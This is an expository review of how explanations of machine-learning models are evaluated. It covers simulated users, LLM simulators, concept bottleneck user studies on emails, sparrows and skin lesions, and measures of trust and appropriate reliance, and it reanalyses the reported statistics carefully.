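An older version of the idea uses a small machine-learning model instead of a language model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, called SimEvals. It trains the small model, the agent, on the information that participants would see, then measures how often the agent gives the right answer on new cases.

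Chen and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, the agent predicted a model's output on the income records from Hase and Bansal's study, and they compared its accuracy with that of the study's participants. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 20 per display. One task was to predict whether the model's output would rise if a given feature rose, and the other was to judge whether the model's training data contained a particular error. SHAP, like LIME, gives every feature an importance score, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The table gives the accuracies for the agents with the most data.

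| Task | Display | Agent (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchor | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | No explanation | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Spot the data error | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | Predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

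When one display was far better for the agent, it was also better for people, but small differences in the agent's scores didn't predict people's scores. In the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with a GAM, and worst with no explanation. People did best with no explanation and worst with SHAP, although the differences between those three groups weren't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on such small differences.

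The first task is a weaker check than Hase and Bansal's forward test, because the agent saw the explanation of each input it was tested on, which Hase and Bansal hid. The human figures also combine results from the forward and counterfactual tests.

A more basic problem with using SimEvals for question-labelled features is that the agent receives only the answers, as a row of numbers, so it would do equally well if the labels were missing or false. Given enough examples, it would also score close to 100 per cent with any complete list of answers, because the answers determine the output. Chen and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody knows in advance whether the explanation contains the necessary information.

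### Simulators that read the labels

A language model can at least take the wording of a feature description into account. The ConSim experiments used models that classify short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Several methods extracted concepts from each model's internal values, and most displays described each concept by the five words that activated it most.

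With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the team ran more than 23,000 tests for about $7. The best extraction method, non-negative matrix factorisation, raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with no explanation. Two other methods lowered it by 1.8 and 2.8 points. The methods ranked similarly when two versions of Gemini 1.5 were the simulators.

The gain depended on hiding the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". When GPT-4o-mini saw the real names and some examples, the better explanations changed its accuracy by less than a point. With the names hidden, they added 4 to 6 points. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini classified the biographies itself when it could see the real names.

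They did not compare any of these rankings with people's, and they acknowledge that there is no proof people would produce the same ones. They justify using language models largely by citing *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which reproduced most of one user study's conclusions, though the results varied by model.

A year later, some of the same researchers published a much more critical paper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the tests with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. On several collections of texts, a simulator that saw only the task and the class names matched the model more than 70 per cent of the time. The model was wrong on half of the texts, as in Hase and Bansal's study, so to reach 70 per cent the simulator had to make the same mistake as the model on at least 40 per cent of the model's errors:

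0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulator therefore shared many of the model's mistakes before anyone had explained the model to it. People might share fewer.

The wording of the explanations often made little difference. For the class "dentist", one method showed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as a concept that counted in favour, while another showed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as one that counted against. Yet both methods led to an average score of 0.712 on the three professions in that test. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own guesses were less reliable.

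Hiding the class names also lets an explanation score well just by revealing them. The researchers added a deliberately useless explanation whose only concepts were the class names. It outscored every real method because it revealed to the simulator that Class_0 meant "surgeon". A question list could score well the same way by including "Is this person a surgeon?", which wouldn't explain how the model recognises surgeons.

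The simulators in this second paper were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and the team ran them without step-by-step reasoning. Larger simulators may make more use of explanations.

### Sorting excerpts with and without a hint

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried verbal feature descriptions on both language models and people. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory, and wanted to know how its behaviour had changed during training.

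The team generated hypotheses in two ways. First, they ran a second model on the game records and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into many separate features, which a language model then grouped and described. Second, they had a language model summarise the games and propose hypotheses directly.

In the human study, participants saw two excerpts per task, one from early in training and one from late, and judged which came later. They did five tasks without a hint, then repeated them with a hypothesis, such as "the model increasingly uses royal titles". The team collected 277 responses from 32 people on 18 hypotheses.

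| Hypothesis: as training goes on, the model… | Source | Correct with the hypothesis (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims spheres of influence more | autoencoder | 100 | +52 |
| focuses more on attacking Germany | language model | 89 | +41 |
| plays an emperor more | autoencoder | 83 | +35 |
| issues more ultimatums | autoencoder | 80 | +32 |
| builds more coalitions against shared enemies | autoencoder | 75 | +27 |
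| analyses opponents' incentives more | autoencoder | 71 | +23 |
| asserts its military strength more | autoencoder | 62 | +15 |
| reflects more on its own manipulation | autoencoder | 60 | +12 |
| offers more explicit exchanges | autoencoder | 46 | −2 |
| proposes more formal non-aggression pacts | autoencoder | 33 | −15 |
| becomes more aggressive in its messages | language model | 33 | −15 |
| produces more garbled text | autoencoder | 29 | −19 |
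| makes fewer tool errors | autoencoder | 25 | −23 |
| becomes more deceptive | language model | 25 | −23 |
| takes more risks | language model | 22 | −26 |
| is eliminated early less often | language model | 20 | −28 |
| uses foreign languages more | autoencoder | 20 | −28 |
| struggles less with submitting orders | language model | 0 | −48 |

Accuracy was higher with eight of the hypotheses and lower with ten. The average across all 18 was just under 49 per cent, almost the same as the 48 per cent without hints.

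Yan and colleagues suggest that many features were too subtle for people to notice in short excerpts. Some excerpt pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. They also think the short format hurt the language model's hypotheses most, because habits such as risk-taking only show over a longer stretch of play.

Another possible cause is that three of the hypotheses describe something that becomes rarer. Accuracy with them was 25, 20 and 0 per cent. People may have picked the excerpt that showed the behaviour as the later one, when it should be the earlier one. They could easily make the same mistake with a negative weight in a question list.

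The 277 responses average about 15 per hypothesis, but they include the tasks without hints, so probably only about eight people per hypothesis saw the hint. With eight responses, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 35 points either way, and even with all 15 it would be 25. Most of the individual changes could therefore be due to chance. The perfect score for spheres of influence is harder to explain that way, but if everyone had guessed, there would still have been about a 7 per cent chance of at least one perfect score among 18 hypotheses with eight responses each.

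The accuracies have a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with about 18 if each came from eight guesses. Some hints probably helped people and others probably misled them. But each hypothesis had only five pairs of excerpts, so some of the variation may come from easy or difficult pairs. The published changes in accuracy don't correct for this. The paper describes a comparison on identical pairs, but every change in the table equals the accuracy minus the same 48 per cent, so the baseline appears to be an average over all the pairs.

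The team had also given the task to three language models. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the models' accuracy by 34 points, while a similar one lowered people's by 28. A hypothesis about challenging Germany raised the models' accuracy by 20 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but a similar one was among the most helpful to people. These comparisons are rough because the models and the people saw different excerpts.

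In this case, tests on language models were a better guide than expert opinion to which source of hypotheses would help people more. The language models benefited significantly from 26 of 29 grouped autoencoder hypotheses and 3 of 14 from the summarising model. People's accuracy rose with 7 of 12 grouped autoencoder hypotheses and 1 of 6 from the summarising model. Three experts, who had only rated the hypotheses, slightly preferred the summarising model's, calling 90 per cent of them helpful against 85 per cent of the grouped autoencoder ones.

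### When a simulator would rank displays correctly

The best argument for substitution is that a simulator needn't be as accurate as people, as long as it puts the displays in the same order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, state a condition for this. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two displays, and e₁ and e₂ the amounts by which the simulator's scores exceed them. The order is sure to be the same if

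|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A simulator that scores 20 points too high with every display will rank them perfectly.

A language model's error as a stand-in for human readers probably varies with the length of the question list. The model can take in hundreds of answers at once, while a person will tire or stop reading. Suppose people score 70 per cent with a list of 10 questions and 62 per cent with a list of 449. If the model scores 10 points higher than people with the short list and 25 points higher with the long one, it will score 80 and 87 per cent. A designer who relies on those scores will choose the long list, although people do better with the short one. ConSim doesn't show how large this effect is, because its prompts left out the less important concepts.

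A simulator may also interpret the questions the same way as the answerer, especially if both are language models from the same family. If it agreed with the answerer on 98 per cent of answers, it would predict the verdict on email C correctly 96 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the earlier reader. Its score would hardly show that "routine update" is a confusing label, which is one of the main things a test with people should reveal.

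Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models rank displays as people do by adapting five human studies for 14 models. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order. This is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three displays. A random order of three correlates positively with the human order half the time and matches it exactly one time in six. In the study where people learned to estimate blood alcohol, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly. That is well above chance, although similar models may succeed or fail together.

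None of the five studies used question-labelled features. The researchers also tried a text-classification task, but the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their scores. The researchers left that task out of the average and advise extra caution with such tasks. Most question-labelled features are for text, so this warning applies to them.

### What to use simulators for

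Simulators are most useful for preparing a human test. Before recruiting anyone, a designer can have a simulator predict the model's outputs without explanations, then replace the inputs whose outputs it predicts too easily. The designer can also test a list that only names the classes alongside the explanations. If the simulator predicts best with that list, the test rewards giving away the answer. A language model can also check whether the excerpts in a task contain the behaviour in question. This check might have caught the foreign-language pairs that contained no foreign language.

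Language models can also help choose which displays to test, if the displays are very different and the gap between them is large. Kenny and colleagues recommend including a condition without explanations, trying several models and piloting the shortlisted displays with people. The results on attacking Germany are a reason to keep borderline candidates on the shortlist. To find out how many questions people can handle, or whether they understand the wording, a designer still has to ask them.

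## Detecting the model's mistakes

A person who can predict a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong. The email classifier gave the fake benefits notice a score of −0.5 because the answerer misclassified it as a routine update. Anyone who adds up the table can predict that the email will get through, but they must also recognise the fraud to know that it shouldn't.

A question list can contain a wrong answer, lead to a wrong prediction, or both:

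| Email | Deadline, attachment, routine update | Score | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake benefits notice | yes, no, yes | −0.5, not flagged | The last answer and the prediction |
| Fake invoice with an attachment that the answerer missed | yes, no, no | 0.7, flagged | The answer about the attachment |
| Genuine request from an accountant to sign an attached form by Friday | yes, yes, no | 1.7, flagged | The prediction |

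If a reader corrects the last answer for the benefits notice, the score rises to 0.7 and the classifier flags the email. Correcting the answer for the invoice changes only the score, because the classifier had already flagged that email. All three answers for the accountant's email are true, so the reader has nothing to correct. To catch that mistake, the reader has to know something the questions don't cover, such as that they hired the accountant last week.

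Researchers therefore need a separate measure of whether people catch the model's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants choose, from six options, the range of a feature in which they think a model of bike demand makes a large error. Measures that mix in people's opinions are harder to interpret. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people looked at product photographs and judged whether a model's prediction seemed correct and whether its explanation was helpful. An explanation counted as effective if the person found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly. Someone who accepted every prediction and called every explanation helpful would get a score equal to the model's accuracy without catching any mistakes.

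### Visible weights and overpriced apartments

In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that the display that helped people most in predicting a model did not help them correct it. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a weighted sum. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and half saw only the predicted price. For nearly all the apartments, both models gave the same price after rounding, so only the presentation differed. The two-feature model was:

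price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without any model. For each of 12 apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers had invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's price for it was:

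3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the model would have priced the home at $816,000. It added $700,000 for two more bathrooms, although a one-bedroom home has little use for them.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting their model's output, and people who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its prices no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights, although copying either model would have served them better. On the invented apartment, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results.

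The evidence from a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms is less clear. The model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price. Yet the estimates of people who saw the weights were further from the actual price in both experiments, and the group without a model came closest.

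People who couldn't see the model's weights wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted too low an output. This mistake was useful because it led them to make lower, more sensible estimates of their own.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and that people's guesses about the model influenced their later estimates. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. People who saw the weights still corrected the inflated prices less than people who didn't. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

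Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider this consistent with information overload. Two weights aren't much to read, though, and people may instead have adopted the model's rule. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two weights estimated prices for new apartments that were closer to the model's than the estimates of people who hadn't, even before they saw the model's price. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 has less reason to find a price of $1.5 million strange.

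The same could happen with a question list. However, these experiments cover only mistakes like the one about the accountant's email, because nobody disputes inputs such as the number of bathrooms in an apartment. One remedy is to ask readers for their own verdict before they see the model's. In the third experiment, 999 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing its weights then did not significantly affect how well they corrected it.

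### Six concepts for emails and sparrows

Participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), could encounter wrong answers as well as wrong predictions. The two studies had 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items with one of four displays:

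- **No support:** only the email or photograph.
- **Label only:** the model's prediction as well.
- **Fixed concepts:** the prediction and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others.
- **Interactive concepts:** the same boxes, but a click switched a concept on or off and the model predicted again.

For the emails, "problem alert", "urgency cue" and "attachment interaction" counted towards fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" counted towards a legitimate message. The bird concepts were features such as a striped chest or a white throat. The instructions gave the class each concept favoured, but not the weights.

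The email study is close to a test of question-labelled text features. Its "urgency cue" concept rewords the deadline question, and small classifiers on top of a text embedding produced the answers, as in CQG-MBQA. One difference is that the six concepts were chosen by hand from features that separated the two classes.

Every participant saw eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified. Participants were not told whether their answers were right. The researchers warned people with AI support that the system could make mistakes, and promised a £5 bonus to the five most accurate people in each group. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications.

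| Display | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 | 74 | 69* |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 | 55* |
| Fixed concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | 50* |
| Interactive concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

The starred figures follow from the other two bird columns, and rounding could shift them by up to 4.5 points.

Both concept displays significantly raised overall accuracy compared with no support. However, anyone who copied the model would have scored 80 per cent, and the label-only groups scored within a point of that. Adding concepts to the label raised overall accuracy by two to four points, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

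Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that concept bottleneck models can help people do better than they would with an AI system that gives no explanation. They base this partly on the bird results, where people did significantly better than with no support when they saw concepts, but not when they saw only the label. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between concepts and the label alone, so these results aren't evidence that concepts help more than the label.

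### What people did when the model was wrong

The model got only two of the ten emails wrong, so averages over all ten are a poor measure of how well people catch its mistakes. On those two emails, people with fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. This is the best evidence in the two studies that a list of concepts helps people resist a wrong prediction. The 13-point gain adds only 2.6 points to the overall average, where it is easy to miss.

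This result is fragile, though, because its p-value is .047, just under the usual threshold of .05, and it rests on at most six different emails. People with interactive concepts saw the same boxes but weren't significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. People without any AI support did about as well as those with fixed concepts. Seeing the concepts therefore seems to have protected people from a misleading label, but there is no sign that it helped them recognise frauds they would have missed on their own.

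With the birds, however, people with concepts were right more often than the label-only group when the model was right, but those with fixed concepts did no better than chance (50 per cent) when it was wrong. People who saw only the photograph were right about 69 per cent of the time on the birds the model got wrong. All three kinds of AI support appear to have lowered that figure, although no single comparison is significant and the set contained only four such photographs. The concepts in this study mostly helped people accept correct predictions.

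The researchers also removed information that people normally use to catch mistakes. They deleted senders' addresses from the emails and replaced the names of people and companies with placeholders, so that participants couldn't rely on cues outside the six concepts. This made the concepts' effect easier to measure, but an employee with a real inbox can see who sent a message and might catch the mistake about the accountant's email that way.

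### Dropping the people who never clicked

In each study, about a third of the people with interactive concepts never changed one. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 such people in the bird study, the group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent, and its advantage over the label-only group became significant (p = .049). This is the only comparison of overall accuracy in which a concept display significantly beat the label alone.

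The comparison is no longer fair, because people who click on boxes may be more motivated than people who don't. The label-only group must also have included less motivated people, but the researchers couldn't identify and remove them because that group had no boxes to ignore.

Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it can't easily explain all of it, because leaving out the corresponding people in the email study didn't bring a comparable improvement. The figures in their supplement weaken this argument. After the exclusion, the interactive group's odds of a correct classification (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), relative to people without support, rose by 36 per cent in the bird study, but they also rose by 24 per cent in the email study. With the emails, people were no more accurate when they changed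 a concept than when they didn't (82 against 83 per cent), so the rise there probably came from who was left in the group.

The bird results are better evidence that clicking itself helped. People were right on 88 per cent of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79 per cent of the others, and the difference remained significant among people who had clicked at least once. But they may have clicked more on photographs whose features were easy to see, and those photographs would also have been easier to classify.

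The bird study lost participants unevenly across its groups. Of the 551 people recruited, 196 failed an attention check: 130 without support, 38 with the label only, 19 with fixed concepts and 9 with interactive concepts. The researchers suspect that people who had no AI output to read overlooked the written instructions in the checks. They assigned the first 400 recruits at random and the last 151 to whichever groups needed more people. The results were the same when they included only the first 400.

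The advantage over the label-only group was significant only on the birds that the model got right, so it also doesn't show that interaction helped people catch mistakes. Bogani and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy after the exclusion mainly to the birds that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent. But the rise from 89 to 91 per cent on the other birds added more to the total, about 1.6 points compared with 1.0, because there were four times as many of them.

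### Repaired and spoiled answers

When people with interactive concepts changed a box, it was usually one that was wrong. They changed 22 per cent of wrong concepts and 9 per cent of correct ones in the email study, and 33 and 5 per cent in the bird study. These rates include people who never clicked. Those who did click changed about half of the wrong concepts in the bird study.

Correct concepts normally outnumber wrong ones, however, so even a low rate of unnecessary changes can add more errors than the repairs remove. If 10 of 100 displayed bird concepts were wrong, people would repair 3.3 of them at the rates above and spoil 4.5 of the 90 correct ones, leaving 11.2 errors instead of 10.

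The actual bird concepts were much less accurate. The supplement gives each concept's accuracy on all 59 test photographs of the two species, which implies that 136 of 354 answers (38 per cent) differed from the reference labels. For the 1,000 test emails, about 10 per cent of answers differed.

| Concepts | Wrong out of 100 | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, assumed error rate | 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
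| Birds, test photographs | 38 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 28.6 |
| Emails, test set | 10 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 15.9 |

If people change a share r of the wrong answers and a share s of the correct ones, they reduce the number of errors only when more than s/(r + s) of all the answers are wrong. That threshold is 13 per cent for the birds and 29 per cent for the emails. Corrections therefore help most when many answers are wrong and could do harm when few are. Blackjack players in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* also made more changes when the model was inaccurate.

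The table is only a rough guide to the studies, because participants saw a selection of the test items and the error rate in that selection may have been different. For each correctly classified bird they saw, at most two of the six concepts were wrong. Participants also made many changes as experiments, since the instructions invited them to click on boxes to see whether the prediction would change. A second click restored the original value.

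Some of the spoiled email answers may be reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on only 74 per cent of the concepts, compared with 90 per cent for the birds.

The researchers had also renamed concepts to make them clearer, but some of the new names do not match what the classifiers were trained to detect. The classifier for "crested head" was trained on labels for a brown crown, while the instructions defined a crest as a small tuft of feathers. The classifier for "warm-coloured eyebrow" was trained on labels for the nape, the back of the neck. A participant who switched off "crested head" because the bird had no tuft was right that the name did not fit, but may have removed a correct detection of a brown crown.

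People left many wrong concepts unchanged, perhaps because they didn't notice them or didn't think they mattered. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI system had used the background of a scene in its decision.

Papers on new models often simulate the user instead, which avoids all these problems. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that captions an image and then classifies the caption. To imitate human intervention, a program inserts the top concept of the correct class into the caption. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. A real user would have to know the correct class to choose that concept, and so would have little need for the model.

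### When correcting the answers can't help

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts work best when people are unsure of the classification and the concepts are easy to see, as with the sparrows. Their supplement points to a simpler reason why changing concepts went with higher accuracy for the birds and not for the emails. They tested how well the readout would do if every concept matched its reference label:

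| | Accuracy with detected concepts (%) | Accuracy with reference concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 92.3 | 93 |
| Birds | 81.4 | 100 |

Even setting every email concept to its reference value would hardly have improved the model. Most of its remaining mistakes were like the one about the accountant's email, where the answers were right but the prediction was wrong. In the bird task, correcting the concepts would have removed every mistake.

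The photographs came from CUB, where labels are set for each species rather than each photograph. Six correct labels therefore identify the species automatically, so the perfect score for the birds is partly an artefact of the labelling. A person who goes by what is visible in a photograph might not get the same result.

Before recruiting anyone, designers can check how much more accurate the readout is with correct answers than with the answerer's. If the difference is small, letting users change the answers can't help much, and designers should look for missing questions or a better readout instead.

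### Confidence and trust

Showing concepts didn't make people noticeably more confident than showing the prediction alone. Participants rated their confidence in each classification, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6. With the emails, confidence was similar in all four groups, and a quarter of all ratings were the highest possible. With the birds, the median was 4 for people with interactive concepts and 3 for people without support, a significant difference. Neither concept group differed significantly from the group shown only the prediction.

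Trust hardly changed either. After the task, people with AI support rated eight statements about the system on a seven-point scale, and the three groups didn't differ significantly on the average or on any single statement. When the researchers excluded people who had never changed a concept, one difference appeared in both studies. The remaining participants agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice (medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails, and 4 against 5 for birds).

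Bogani and colleagues think that working with the concepts may have reduced trust in the model's abilities. But people who already trusted the system less may have been more inclined to click. The lower ratings were also less accurate, because the model did outperform novices. It was right on 80 per cent of the items, while people without support were right on 76 per cent of the emails and 73 per cent of the birds.

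Trust might depend on whether the displayed concepts are correct. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the birds that the model had classified correctly and counted the wrong concepts on each display. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a person would agree with the model by an estimated 0.72, which would lower a 90 per cent chance of agreement to about 87 per cent. With interactive concepts, the estimated odds rose slightly with each wrong concept (by a factor of 1.21 in the results table, but 1.12 in the text).

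The two displays differed significantly (p = .042), but neither trend was significant on its own. The 95 per cent interval for fixed concepts runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so wrong concepts could have made people much less likely or somewhat more likely to agree with the model. No display had more than two wrong concepts, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

If the effect is real, it may have little to do with how well people understood the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) raises this problem with earlier experiments, where incorrect explanations reduced the accuracy of people and AI systems working together. People may have misunderstood the model, or they may have stopped trusting it. In the fake invoice example, a reader who notices the missed attachment might decide that the classifier is unreliable and ignore its correct warning.

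## Confidence, trust and reliance

A reader who ignores the classifier's correct warning about the fake invoice relies on it too little. A reader who lets the fake benefits notice through because the classifier did relies on it too much. Many studies can't show whether an explanation helps people avoid both mistakes, because they measure something related and call it trust. Four things are easy to confuse:

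- Confidence is how sure people are of their own decision, such as that an email is fraudulent.
- Stated trust is what people say about the model, such as that they would let it sort their mail.
- Agreement is how often people's final decisions match the model's.
- Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Someone can be certain that an email is genuine and distrust the filter for flagging it, so confidence and trust needn't rise together. Agreement and appropriate reliance can also differ. Suppose the email classifier is right about eight of ten emails, and two readers, Anna and Ben, each go along with it on eight:

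| | Classifier right (8 emails) | Classifier wrong (2 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader follows it | Anna 8, Ben 6 (appropriate) | Anna 0, Ben 2 (over-reliance) |
| Reader overrules it | Anna 0, Ben 2 (under-reliance) | Anna 2, Ben 0 (appropriate) |

Both agree with the classifier 80 per cent of the time, but Anna judges all ten emails correctly and Ben only six. A simple subtraction captures the difference:

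discrimination = share of right predictions followed − share of wrong predictions followed

Anna's score is 100 − 0, or 100 points, and Ben's is 75 − 100, or −25. Someone who accepts every prediction scores 0.

People's own skill also raises this score. A reader who never looks at the classifier's predictions and judges 80 per cent of emails correctly, both where the classifier is right and where it is wrong, will match 80 per cent of its right predictions and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. That gives a discrimination of 60 points without any reliance on the classifier. To measure what the classifier contributed, an experiment needs a group that works without it, or participants who commit to an answer before they see the classifier's.

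### Trust ratings and actual performance

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches how often the model is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) measured it as the distance between people's ratings and the model's performance. In the study, 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image appeared beside an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a saliency map. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

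The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so a question about trust may mostly measure how accurate people think the model is. Even a perfect match between rating and performance wouldn't show that people know which predictions to doubt. Anna and Ben could both rate their trust at 80 and count as perfectly calibrated, even if only Anna knew which predictions to doubt.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed. They also varied the introduction to the system. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference. Showing them that a slight blur or rotation could change a prediction affected some ratings made during the task, but not consistently.

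Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the system was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set explained about 6 per cent of the variation in trust ratings during the task, but about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration. The larger figure could arise even if nobody noticed how good the predictions were, although Ventura and colleagues take it as a sign that people did. If everyone rated their trust at 70, the gap between trust and accuracy would be 0 points for people whose set had 70 per cent accuracy and 20 points for those whose set had 50 per cent, so the set would explain all the variation in calibration. The 6 per cent figure is a better guide, and it suggests that people responded only modestly to what they saw.

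### Skin diagnoses with concept sliders

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) measured trust by agreement. Their paper, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, reports two experiments with concept bottleneck models. In one, 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten photographs of melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model detected 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. Its readout was a small neural network, so the clinicians couldn't have recomputed the result by adding up weights.

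All the clinicians saw the model's diagnosis and a slider for each concept, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If they moved a slider, the model updated its diagnosis. Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps. The model correctly diagnosed seven of the ten photographs. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judgements | Number | Agreed with the model's initial diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
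| No slider moved | 88 | 72 (81.8%) |
| At least one slider moved | 32 | 21 (65.6%) |
| All | 120 | 93 (77.5%) |

Furby and colleagues compare these rates with the model's 70 per cent accuracy. They conclude that clinicians trusted the model too much when they did not move the sliders, and that moving the sliders helped them match their trust to the model's accuracy.

Clinicians agreed with the model on 81.8 per cent of the 88 judgements made without using the slider. If the model had been right on 70 per cent of those judgements, clinicians would have accepted a wrong prediction on at least 11.8 per cent of them, even if they had accepted every right one. That would be at least 39 per cent of the model's errors in that group.

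But the model's 70 per cent accuracy is for all ten photographs, and the clinicians chose when to use the sliders. They may have used them mostly on photographs where the diagnosis looked wrong. Seven clinicians moved a slider, and each saw three wrong diagnoses, so up to 21 of the 32 judgements made with a slider could have been about wrong diagnoses. The model's accuracy on the other 88 judgements could therefore have been anywhere from 59 to 83 per cent. If it was 83 per cent, the clinicians could have agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time without accepting any errors.

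The full set of 120 judgements supports a firmer conclusion. The model was right on 84 of them and the clinicians agreed with it on 93, so they accepted at least nine of its 36 errors, or a quarter. Their own accuracy was 78.3 per cent. If they had only two diagnoses to choose from, they must have accepted about half of the model's errors and followed about 90 per cent of its right predictions. Their discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was therefore roughly 41 points. The percentages don't fit together exactly, but the discrepancy is only one response.

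No clinicians worked without the model, so nobody can tell how many of those errors clinicians would have made anyway. A photograph that the model gets wrong may also mislead a dermatologist.

The lower agreement after slider use is also weak evidence of better calibration. A clinician who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to move a slider, so the doubt may have come before the slider use. As Anna and Ben show, an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't mean that people are overruling the model's errors.

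Agreement in the 32 judgements rises from 65.6 to 78.1 per cent if clinicians can match any diagnosis the model gave, before or after they moved a slider. Furby and colleagues count it this way because a clinician might side with an earlier diagnosis. But there are only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who makes the model switch will match one of its answers whatever they choose. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis alone was still 65.6 per cent.

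Moving the sliders made little difference to accuracy. Clinicians who used them were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the others. Only 14 of the 93 slider changes altered the diagnosis. Clinicians who saw saliency maps were right more often than those who didn't (81.7 against 75.0 per cent), but each group had six clinicians and the difference was four diagnoses.

### Following advice at Blackjack

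In the other experiment, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half of the players used a model that, in tests, chose the best move according to a strategy guide 98.9 per cent of the time, and the rest used one that did so 81.3 per cent of the time.

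The less accurate model still got 96.4 per cent of its concept answers right. Furby and colleagues mistakenly compare players' agreement to the concept accuracies, which makes the less accurate model look much better than it was.

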